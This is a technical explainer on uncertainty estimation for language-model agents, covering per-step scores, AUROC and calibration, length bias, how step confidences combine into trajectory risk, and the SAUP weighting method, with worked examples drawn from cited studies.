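# Uncertainty estimation across the reasoning steps of language models, and whether it can be trusted

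## Steps, trajectories and uncertainty scores

Uncertainty quantification assigns a language model's output a number that estimates how likely the output is to be wrong. Most methods come from question answering, where a model gives one answer to one question. Language models now also work as agents, which reason about a task, take actions such as web searches or database changes, read the results, and repeat until they finish. One round of thought, action and result is a step, and the full sequence from the task to the outcome is a trajectory. A mistake in an early step can ruin everything that follows, even when the last step looks fine on its own. To catch such failures, uncertainty propagation scores every step and combines the scores into one estimate of whether the whole trajectory will fail.

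*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that makes a costly booking, modifies a database or issues a command nobody can undo. A good estimate of how likely the agent is to fail would let somebody stop it, check its work or restart it. Whether existing scores are good enough for that is an open question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

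### A trajectory in the ReAct format

Much of the work on agents assumes a format that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*. The model alternates between thoughts, which are free text and don't affect the environment, and actions, after which the environment returns an observation. In their question-answering experiments, the environment was a limited Wikipedia interface with three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, or a list of similar titles if the page did not exist. "Lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" ended the run with an answer. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, learned the format from six hand-written examples in its prompt.

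In one of their runs, which they print in abridged form, the agent has to determine whether the board game San Marco or the board game About Time came out first. It begins with a sensible plan to search for both and compare. The search for San Marco returns text about a place in Venice. In its next thought, the agent notes that San Marco is a district of Venice and moves on to the other title without remarking that this is the wrong San Marco. The search for About Time finds no page. In its last thought, the agent describes About Time as a 2013 film and concludes that San Marco came first. It then answers "San Marco" without indicating that it never found either board game.

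The answer matched the answer key, but Yao and colleagues classify the run as a "false positive", their label for a correct answer that rests on invented reasoning or facts. They read 50 correct ReAct runs and classified 6% as false positives, compared with 14% of 50 correct runs in which the model reasoned in writing without searching. Such runs make uncertainty scores harder to test, because an evaluation that checks only the final answer would count a flag on the San Marco run as a false alarm, even though the reasoning was flawed.

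Usually, though, an agent that makes an early mistake fails the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the software can compute how many more actions the agent needs to reach its goal. A step counts as an error if it lengthens the remaining plan. The first error came on average about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B, both small open-weight models. The agents put their confidence in that action at 0.86 and 0.84, respectively. Only 10% and 8% of the runs with an error succeeded.

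### Scoring a single step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. For an output $s$ with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$ after a prompt $x$, the sequence likelihood is

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

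where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. A low value means an unsure model, or else just a long output. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a likelihood of 0.35, and fifty such tokens give 0.005, although the model was equally sure of every one of them.

The usual repair is to average instead of multiplying:

$$U(s) = -\frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

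This comes to 0.105 for both outputs above. The agent literature often calls it length-normalised entropy, which is a bit loose, because entropy is an average over all the outputs the model might have produced. It is estimated by sampling several outputs and averaging their values of $U$, whereas the formula above gives the value for a single output. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the single-output version in *SAUP*, a propagation method that weights each step by the agent's situation. They call it "normalized entropy" and print it without the minus sign.

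Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, start from a different complaint. A model that hesitates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is unsure about wording and quite sure about the capital of France, but token probabilities mix the two kinds of doubt together. Their semantic entropy therefore works on meanings. One samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group $c$, and takes the entropy over the groups:

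$$P_c = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P_c \log P_c$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two leaves groups of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", no answers would merge and the semantic entropy would also be 0.94.

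Kuhn and colleagues group answers by using a smaller language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. Its results matched their hand labels in 92.7% of cases on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another. It is less clear how well the idea carries over to agents. Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task as well as on what the words mean. For example, changing one digit of the date in a booking request barely changes the text but results in a very different action.

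The other approach is to ask the model. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score:

$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"True"} \mid x, s, \text{"Is this answer true or false?"})$$

The wording of the question varies. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) adapts the method to agents by showing the model the whole trajectory up to its final action.

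Stated confidence is simpler still, since the model writes down a number. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes one between 0 and 100 at every step. In one successful seven-step run on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the numbers were 70, 65, 60, 55, 85, 90 and 95. Both P(True) and a model's stated confidence in its own answer are self-assessment scores. Unlike the likelihood and the entropies, they go up when the model is surer, so subtracting them from 1, on a 0-to-1 scale, gives an uncertainty.

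What a user can compute depends on what the model's provider makes available.

| Score | Token probabilities | Extra samples | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | needed | none | none |
| Length-normalised entropy, one output | needed | none | none |
| Semantic entropy | needed, except in a version that only counts samples | several | the samples, plus the grouping |
| P(True) | needed for the word "True" | none | one more call |
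| Stated confidence | not needed | none | a line of output, or one more call |

Oh and colleagues observe that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, and Li and colleagues tested only open-weight models for this reason. Any model can be sampled repeatedly, but this gets expensive for agents. One can resample a single step, or run the whole task several times and measure how far the runs agree, which gives a consistency score. Bouchard and Chauhan used three additional full runs per task for this score. For a closed model, the realistic choices are mostly to ask it how confident it is or to run it again.

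### Ranking failures above successes

Researchers most often judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve is not needed to understand the number. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write it as a probability over pairs:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_i < u_j \mid i \text{ correct}, j \text{ wrong})$$

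The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trajectory has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half.

If three correct trajectories have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.5, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong trajectory. The wrong trajectory at 0.5 has higher uncertainty than all three correct ones, and the wrong one at 0.3 has higher uncertainty than only two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For comparison, the confidence that agents stated at their final step averaged 0.85 in Li and colleagues' web-research tests.

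Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Values below 0.5 also occur, and mean that the score tends to give successes more uncertainty than failures, so a user who trusted it would do worse than one who ignored it. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring all five uncertainties leaves it at 0.83. It therefore doesn't measure whether an uncertainty of 0.3 means a 30% chance of failure.

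### Calibration

That is the business of calibration. A confidence is calibrated if, among all the cases where it equals $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out to be correct. Of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. To measure how far a score falls short of this, one sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

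Here acc is the share of correct cases in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Say a model answers 100 questions, 50 at confidence 0.9 and 50 at 0.6. If it gets 40 of the first group right and 30 of the second, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the error is 0.05. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and Lin and colleagues note that a different choice can change which of two methods has the lower error.

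A confidence score can rank trajectories perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent assigns its three correct trajectories confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and its two wrong ones 0.96 and 0.95. Every correct trajectory scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.97 and the success rate is 0.6, so with all five in one bin the calibration error is 0.37. If the agent instead assigns 0.6 to all five, the calibration error drops to zero, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because the scores are all tied, and the score no longer helps identify the two failures.

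The second case occurs in practice. In one of Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the Llama agent's stated chance of success had a calibration error of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.293, well below chance. They then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with the success rate observed around it and never reverses the order. The calibration error fell below 0.001, which would have put the corrected forecast first in a table that listed only calibration errors. But the AUROC rose only to 0.498, because the correction had flattened nearly all the confidences to the average success rate of 0.11. These figures pool the confidences from all the steps of the runs, so they don't show calibration at particular points along a trajectory.

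Poor ranking is a more serious fault than poor calibration. If a score ranks well but is badly calibrated, one can correct it by checking how often each range of scores has led to failure, given enough finished trajectories with known outcomes. This correction can't make a constant score rank well. There is also some evidence that overconfident scores can be more useful than well-calibrated ones. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that scores with good overall calibration often do poorly at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. For choosing among several attempts at one problem, a score that separates right from wrong answers well is more useful, even if it is too high everywhere.

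Developers tend to check only one of the two properties. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists how several dozen scoring methods are evaluated, and most of the methods that compare repeated samples are evaluated only on ranking. A high published AUROC therefore often leaves open whether the score works as a probability.

### Answering only when the score is good enough

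In selective prediction, a system returns an answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise declines or hands the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the AUROC example, accepting trajectories with an uncertainty of up to 0.2 covers two of the five, with no errors. Raising the limit to 0.3 accepts three trajectories, one of which is wrong. At 0.4, one of four is wrong, and with no limit, two of five are wrong.

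The ranking determines which combinations of coverage and risk are possible. Calibration matters when somebody has to choose the threshold in advance. An operator who wants every accepted answer to have at least a 90% chance of being right can set the threshold on a calibrated confidence to 0.9. With a score that only ranks, the operator needs past runs with known outcomes to find the equivalent threshold. Declining is also more complicated for agents than for question answering, because an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave work unfinished or may already have taken a step that nobody can reverse.

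### The trouble with length

Trajectories vary widely in length, and length can make an uncertainty score look better than it is. This happens when two conditions are met, and both commonly hold for agents.

The first problem is that the score grows with length. Sequence likelihood has this problem within a single output, as in the fifty-token example. Kuhn and colleagues note that the likelihood shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens, so its negative logarithm grows in proportion to that number. Adding up uncertainties over a trajectory has the same effect, because each further step adds a term that is zero or positive.

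The second is that longer trajectories fail more often. Lin and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia pages. The agent could take at most six steps. It succeeded in 77.1% of the 201 trajectories that ended after exactly three steps, but in 13.3% of the 15 that reached the limit. Many of those 15 never gave an answer.

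A score that assigned an uncertainty of 0.1 to every step, regardless of content, would total 0.3 for the three-step runs and 0.6 for the six-step runs. Its AUROC on those 216 trajectories would be 0.60, even though it only counts steps. Lin and colleagues tried something similar on all 300 trajectories. A simple statistical model given only the position within the run and the run's total length reached an AUROC of 0.645, against 0.591 for the success probabilities that the agent stated. Nobody could use that model while an agent is working, because the total length is unknown until the end. When it was given only the number of steps so far, its AUROC was 0.562.

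Grading can also introduce a length bias. Many studies of question answering judge whether an answer is correct by its word overlap with a short reference answer, which marks down long answers even when they are right. An uncertainty score that also penalises long answers then appears to predict mistakes. Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores with seven ways of grading, on four datasets and four models. Under the word-overlap measures, answer length alone did about as well as proper uncertainty scores. Grading by another language model agreed better with human annotators, and under it length came last. They also prove that grading errors unrelated to the score only pull the AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors that share a cause with the score can push the AUROC up or down and change which method ranks first.

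Dividing by length helps, but Kuhn and colleagues interpret it as assuming that longer outputs are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but sometimes clearly false. It is doubtful for agents, because an agent that keeps searching often has not found what it needs. Length is then a sign of trouble, and dividing by it discards that information. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for trajectories of different lengths and comparing every score with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken and the number it is allowed.

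## What probability theory says about combining steps

The obvious way to score a trajectory is to multiply the confidences of its steps, but Lin and colleagues show that the product can be badly wrong even when the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated. If an agent is 90% sure of each of two steps, multiplying gives 81% confidence in both. Adding up uncertainties is often equivalent to multiplying confidences, because the negative logarithm of a product is the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors.

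### Two calibrated steps

Their example is an agent that takes two steps and needs both to succeed. Both steps succeed if a single fair coin lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at each step. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the agent completes the task half the time. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, a confidence of 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated for each step and the product is still 0.25, but the agent never completes the task.

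In the example, the step scores are the same in both cases, but the right answers are 0.5 and 0. Any fixed formula that takes only those scores as input, whether a product, an average or a maximum, gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets at least one wrong. A method that gets both right also needs information about how the steps depend on each other.

For two steps, a single number captures the dependence. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $p_t$ be the probability that it succeeds, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Then

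$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}$$

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their correlation is 0.5, both succeed with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The product, 0.81, is slightly low. It can't be far off here, because two steps that each fail 10% of the time both succeed between 80% and 90% of the time, whatever the correlation. The product can be far off when steps are unreliable, as with the coin, or when there are many of them.

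Positive correlation between two steps makes the chance that both succeed higher than the product of their individual success probabilities. Multiplication is therefore too pessimistic when early errors make later errors more likely. The failures are concentrated in fewer trajectories, so more trajectories have no errors.

### Three steps or more

With three steps, knowing each step's failure rate and the correlation between every pair is no longer enough to determine the probability that at least one step fails. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives an example in which each step fails half the time and any two fail together 27% of the time. Two different systems could have these rates. In the first, no step fails in 27% of runs, exactly two fail in 69%, and all three fail in 4%. In the second, no step fails in 4% of runs, exactly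 one fails in 69%, and all three fail in 27%. All the pairwise correlations are 0.08 in both systems, but at least one step fails in 73% of runs in the first and 96% in the second. If the steps were independent, the figure would be 87.5%.

Whether or not the steps are independent, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Li uses this rule, called the union bound, to guarantee an overall error rate for short security pipelines. The bound is nearly useless for long trajectories. If each of fifty steps has a 2% chance of failing, the bound is 100%. The chance of at least one failure also can't be below 2%, because any single step fails that often, so the step failure rates alone only place it between 2% and 100%.

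### The exact product and the hazard

There is a product that is always exact. The chance of getting through two steps is the chance of getting through step 1, times the chance that step 2 succeeds among the runs in which step 1 did. Repeating the argument for each further step gives

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t, \qquad q_t = \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1)$$

where $R$ is the probability that all $T$ steps succeed. When the coin makes both steps succeed or fail together, $q_1$ is 0.5 and $q_2$ is 1, so $R$ is 0.5. When the steps need opposite sides of the coin, $q_2$ is 0 and so is $R$. For the two steps at 0.9 with a correlation of 0.5, $q_2$ is 0.95, and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

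The risk $\lambda_t = 1 - q_t$ is called the hazard, a term from survival analysis for the risk of dying in a given period among those alive at its start. If the hazard is the same at every step, $R = (1-\lambda)^T$. A 2% hazard leaves a 36% chance of success after 50 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves this formula for the task length at which the chance of success drops to a chosen level $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln(1-\lambda)$ steps. The chance of success falls below 50% at step 35 with a 2% hazard and at step 69 with a 1% hazard.

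To get a correct trajectory score from this formula, one would need the probability that each step succeeds given that no earlier step has gone wrong. A model's confidence usually differs from this probability because it depends on the visible history, which may contain a mistake that the agent has missed. In the San Marco run, the agent searched for About Time just after mistaking a district of Venice for a board game. High confidence in that search would have been reasonable, since the search itself was sensible, but it would not have been an estimate of $q_t$, which applies only to runs with no earlier mistakes.

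A step's hazard can be estimated only from past runs with no earlier error, so later steps have fewer usable runs. Out of 1,000 runs with a 2% hazard at each step, about 372 are still free of errors when step 50 begins, compared with about six if the hazard is 10%.

### Is the hazard constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's success rate falls roughly exponentially with task length, measured by how long a human would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would manage 80% success only on tasks about a third as long. Later fits to similar data suggested that the hazard, the chance of failing at a given moment after succeeding so far, falls as a task goes on rather than staying constant, and Ord changed position in 2026.

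Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't support that conclusion, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks have a hazard of 1% per step and the other half 10%. Overall, 5.5% of runs fail at step 1. By step 21, most runs on the harder tasks have already failed, and only about 2.2% of the remaining runs fail at that step. The hazard seems to fall by more than half, although it is constant within every task.

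The same example shows one way step outcomes can be correlated without one error causing another. Hard tasks are hard at every step, so a failure at one step suggests the task is hard and that other steps are more likely to fail too. A confidence score that reflected each task's difficulty would account for this kind of dependence. It would be 0.99 at every step of the easy tasks and 0.90 at every step of the hard ones, and the product of the scores would be correct for both. Dependence caused by unnoticed mistakes is harder to account for, because the history may contain no sign of it.

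Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked through 100 chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next, with eight runs of each chain at each length. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. A follow-up traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task continued to 96. Hazards measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

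*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a reliability study of ten models, reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. A constant hazard would give 33.0% on the longer tasks. The study attributes such shortfalls to positive correlation between errors. By the two-step formula, however, positive correlation should raise the success rate if each step is as reliable as before. A better explanation seems to be that steps get less reliable in longer tasks. The study's figures on early failures also suggest this. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and at that stage there was little earlier work for an error to carry over from.

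### How far off the ordinary product can be

Lin and colleagues also bound the error from multiplying the ordinary success rates $p_t$ instead of the conditional ones:

$$|R - P| \le |q_2 - p_2| + |q_3 - p_3| + \dots + |q_T - p_T|, \qquad q_k - p_k = \rho_k\,\sigma_k \sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}$$

Here $P = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$ is the product of the ordinary success rates, $\sigma_k$ is defined as in the two-step formula, $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that the first $k-1$ steps all succeed, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between that event and success at step $k$. The proof replaces each $p_k$ by $q_k$ in turn. Each replacement changes the product by $q_k - p_k$ times other probabilities, which are at most 1. In the example with two steps at 0.9, the bound is 0.05 and the actual error is 0.045.

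The square root weakens the bound on long trajectories, because it grows as $R_{k-1}$ shrinks. With a 10% hazard, the chance of getting through 19 steps is 0.135 and the square root is 2.5. For a 20-step trajectory with this hazard, the bound exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound then gives no information. It is most useful for short trajectories and nearly independent steps, where the product is already a decent approximation.

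The sign of the error is more useful than its size. If all the $\rho_k$ are positive, the product of ordinary success rates underestimates the chance that every step is correct. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues helps explain why. They had models keep a running sum, looking up and adding one new number at each turn, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, although models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. A run that has gone wrong tends to produce further errors, which lower the average success rate of late steps. These further errors don't change the chance of an error-free run, because they occur only in runs that have already failed.

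So if a product of stated confidences overestimates success, positive dependence between steps can't be the reason, and the first thing to check is whether the confidences themselves are too high.

### Failed steps that the agent can repair

All of this assumes that a trajectory succeeds exactly when every step does. An agent that repeats a failed search or revises its plan breaks this assumption, and the effect can be large. Suppose a task has ten stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability 0.80, fails harmlessly with probability 0.15 and fails fatally with probability 0.05. If every failure were final, the agent would complete the task with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 0.11. If it can keep retrying after harmless failures, it completes each stage with probability 0.80/0.85, or 0.94, and all ten with probability 0.55.

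Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, generalise this calculation. They sort an agent's steps into a few states, such as planning or reading a tool result, and estimate from past runs how often each state leads to another state, to success or to fatal failure. If the matrix $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between states and the vector $r$ holds the probabilities of going straight to success, the chance of eventual success from each state is $(I-Q)^{-1}r$. The model also gives the chance of success within a set number of steps, which matters because retries use up the agent's budget.

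On seven controlled collections of traces, the model predicted the share of held-out runs that had succeeded by any given step to within 0.053. Tran-Truong and Le leave raw trajectories from agent benchmarks to future work. The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. They test this assumption, but an undetected mistake from much earlier could violate it.

In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, where an error is a step that lengthens the remaining plan, agents often repaired their mistakes. After a first error, the plan returned to its earlier length in 60% of the affected runs for Qwen3.5-9B and 63% for Llama-3.1-8B. Few of the affected runs succeeded, however, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent undoing the damage. The assumption also failed in the other direction. By their figures, about 68 of the 311 Qwen runs without an error still failed,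 probably because a step that leaves the plan the same length does not count as an error, so an agent can use up its 50 steps without making an error or reaching its goal.

### Labelling a step by whether success is still possible

One can avoid these problems by counting step $t$ as a success if the task can still succeed after it, even if the step failed at its own aim. A step that looks fine but makes success impossible counts as a failure. By definition, a trajectory then succeeds exactly when all its steps do.

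The new label also handles the case in which the two steps need opposite sides of the coin. The task cannot succeed after step 1, whichever way the coin fell, so step 1 always fails under this label. A confidence of 0.5 in step 1 is therefore no longer calibrated, and calibrated step scores can no longer make an impossible task look possible.

Nobody can assign the new label from the step alone. Judging whether the task can still succeed is much the same problem as estimating the trajectory's chance of success, which the step scores were meant to help with. The standard approximation is to restart the agent several times from each intermediate point and count how often it succeeds. For a 50-step run, ten restarts from every step add roughly 12,000 steps. Even then, if the agent has a 5% chance of success from a given point, all ten restarts will fail about 60% of the time, making success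 from that point look impossible. If the agent sends messages or deletes files, restarting may not be possible at all. Labelled long trajectories are scarce partly because this label, which determines the outcome, takes much more work to obtain than the local label, which doesn't.

### How strongly step errors depend on each other

Lin and colleagues found few direct measurements of this dependence in the literature, so they made their own. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, and a chain counted as correct only if all four answers were right. The questions came from either GSM8K, a set of school math problems, or TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model answered each chain in either one shared conversation or four separate ones, with 150 chains for each combination of question set and conversation setup.

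The errors were correlated only for mathematics problems in a shared conversation, where the correlation was 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). The other three correlations were below 0.02. One positive result in four tests, with no correction for multiple testing, is weak evidence that errors are correlated. The design also made low correlations likely because no question depended on the answer to another, so the results are of little use for judging agents.

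For the mathematics problems in a shared conversation, the product of the model's four stated confidences averaged 0.840, but the model got the whole chain right 42.0% of the time. Multiplying the actual success rates at the four positions gives 0.372. Overconfidence at single steps therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring the correlation between steps lowered it by 0.048. A simple statistical model fitted to summaries of the four confidences, without information about dependence between steps, cut the calibration error from 0.420 to 0.145. In this experiment, dependence between steps caused much less error than overconfidence at each step.

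ALFWorld gives better evidence about agents, because later actions build on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues analysed 512 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and 416 by Llama-3.1-8B. Each model played 134 games about three or four times. They calculated the correlation between success at a step and having no failed steps before it, under three definitions of a successful step. Comparing repeated runs of the same game holds its difficulty fixed, so any remaining correlation should reflect earlier errors affecting later steps.

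| A step succeeds if | Qwen3.5-9B (95% interval) | Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| it does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the action is admissible | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| it makes strict progress | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The dependence seems real, but its size varies about tenfold with the definition. The most lenient definition barely distinguishes between steps, since 96% of the Llama agent's steps satisfy it. For Qwen, the correlation under that definition fell from 0.079 to 0.035 after controlling for the game, so more than half of it came from some games being harder than others.

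Even this weak correlation has a noticeable effect over many steps. Under the lenient definition, the product of Qwen's step success rates puts the chance of a clean record after 20 steps at 0.490, but the true figure was 0.622. After 50 steps, the product is 0.139 and the true figure 0.274. The product is too low in both cases, as positive correlation implies. The bound on its error is 0.233 at 20 steps and 0.757 at 50, where it is almost uninformative. A run with a clean record can also still fail the task. The 0.274 appears to describe the runs still going at step 50, nearly all of which failed.

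These results come from one simulated environment and two fairly small models, and the labels depend on how the environment's planner measures progress. Lin and colleagues also excluded 96 runs from the Llama figures because the planner took too long on at least one step.

Li measured dependence in a two-stage pipeline in which language models first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. A stage fails if the true label is missing from the set of candidates it keeps. The correlation between failures ranged from 0 to 0.78 across models and datasets and averaged about 0.30. Earlier measurements were close to 1 because the category chosen at the first stage determined which labels were available at the second, so a mistake at the first made the second fail automatically. Li also paired stages run by different models and found that the remaining correlation reflected inputs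 that were hard at both stages, rather than anything peculiar to a single model. That fits with the drop in the ALFWorld correlation when the game is held fixed. Some of the apparent spread of errors through a trajectory is due to tasks that are hard throughout.

### Ranking without correct probabilities

The coin example shows that no fixed formula over step scores can give the right probability for every agent. The combined score may still assign higher uncertainty to failures than to successes, but theory doesn't guarantee this. Some propagation methods add up entropy instead, which gives no better guarantee, since an agent's entropy can be high simply because several actions would all work.

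On ALFWorld, with all steps of all runs pooled, the running product of Qwen's stated step confidences had a calibration error of 0.193 but an AUROC of 0.732. A model given only the number of steps taken so far had a higher AUROC, 0.755. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.662 for the product and 0.768 for the step count. Since the product shrinks with every step, much of its ranking ability on ALFWorld may come from its dependence on the number of steps. On the much shorter HotpotQA runs, the product had the higher AUROC, 0.630 compared with 0.562 for the step count.

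A method needs information beyond the step scores to do better than this in general. SAUP uses the content of the trajectory to give more weight to steps where the agent seems to have strayed from the question or misread what it found.

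## How SAUP weights each step by the agent's situation

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) multiplies the uncertainty of each step by a weight that should be large where the agent has gone off course. Zhao and colleagues released it as a preprint in December 2024. Zhao, Li and colleagues revised it as *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* for the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2025.

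In SAUP, "situational awareness" means that the score depends on the context of each step, that is, whether the agent has strayed from the question and whether its actions return what it was looking for. A separate program, not the agent, works this out from the text of the trajectory. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a method for agents that talk to users, uses the phrase in much the same way. In AI safety, the phrase usually refers instead to a model's knowledge of itself, for example that it is a language model or that somebody is testing it.

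### The weighted root mean square

For each step $n$ of an $N$-step trajectory, SAUP computes a step uncertainty $U_n$ and a situational weight $W_n$. It then combines them into one number:

$$U_{\text{agent}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(W_n U_n)^2}$$

In an invented run of three steps, the uncertainties are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. If all the weights are 1, the score is 0.238. If the agent goes off course at the last step and that step gets a weight of 3, the last term becomes 0.6 and the score rises to 0.404. Giving that weight to the second step instead, where the agent was less sure, would raise the score to 0.545.

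SAUP's output is a ranking score, not a probability, so a score of 0.404 does not mean a 40% chance of failure. The formula has no upper limit. With a weight of 10 on the last step, the score would be 1.17.

Zhao and colleagues justify the root mean square partly by its robustness to outliers, but squaring makes the score more sensitive to them. If nine steps have an uncertainty of 0.1 and a tenth has 1.0, the arithmetic mean is 0.19 and the root mean square is 0.33. The geometric mean, which they mention as another option, is 0.13. Sensitivity to a single bad step is arguably an advantage for catching failures, but it fades in long runs. If one step has a weighted uncertainty of 1 and the rest have 0, the score is 0.45 in a five-step run and 0.14 in a fifty-step run.

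Dividing by $N$ means that extra steps do not raise the score by themselves, as they would in a sum. "Propagation" is a slightly loose name for the formula, since no step's uncertainty feeds into the next one's. With fixed weights, shuffling the steps would not change the result. SAUP can therefore capture how early problems affect later steps only through the weights or through the agent's own token probabilities, which depend on the history.

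### The uncertainty of one step

SAUP can use any single-step score. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues average the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a step's thought and action. They omit the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking under a plain average but doesn't matter here because the formula squares every term. The printed equation also wrongly equates this average with the product of the token probabilities divided by the number of tokens. For two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the average is −0.105 and the other expression is 0.405. They presumably meant the average, because the other expression would still rise with the model's confidence after squaring.

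The ACL version instead scores the thought and the action separately and adds the results:

$$U_n = U_n^T + U_n^A, \qquad U_n^R = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i=1}^{|R|} \log P(a_i \mid Q, Z_{n-1}, a_{<i})\right]$$

Here $R$ is either the thought or the action, $a_i$ are its tokens, $Q$ is the question and $Z_{n-1}$ is the trajectory before this step.

The change matters because thoughts are usually much longer than actions. Suppose one step has a 40-token thought with an average uncertainty of 0.1 and a 5-token action with an average of 0.8. A second step has the same lengths, but averages of 0.3 and 0.1. Pooling the tokens gives 0.178 for the first step and 0.278 for the second. Adding the two averages gives 0.9 and 0.4, which reverses the order. The newer formula seems better suited to agents, because actions affect the environment and thoughts don't, but it is a different score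 from the pooled one.

The ACL formula also takes an expectation, $\mathbb{E}$, over all the thoughts or actions the model might have written, so it needs several samples, unlike the single-output score. Zhao and colleagues do not report a number of samples. They also mark predictive entropy, a baseline that averages over possible outputs, as unavailable for GPT-4o, yet they report SAUP scores for that model. This suggests that they computed their reported scores from only the one output the agent produced at each step, as in the preprint.

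Another problem is that the formula, as written, conditions the action on the question and the earlier steps, but not on the thought the agent has just written. Computing it this way would mean running the model again without the thought, which SAUP's implementation probably doesn't do.

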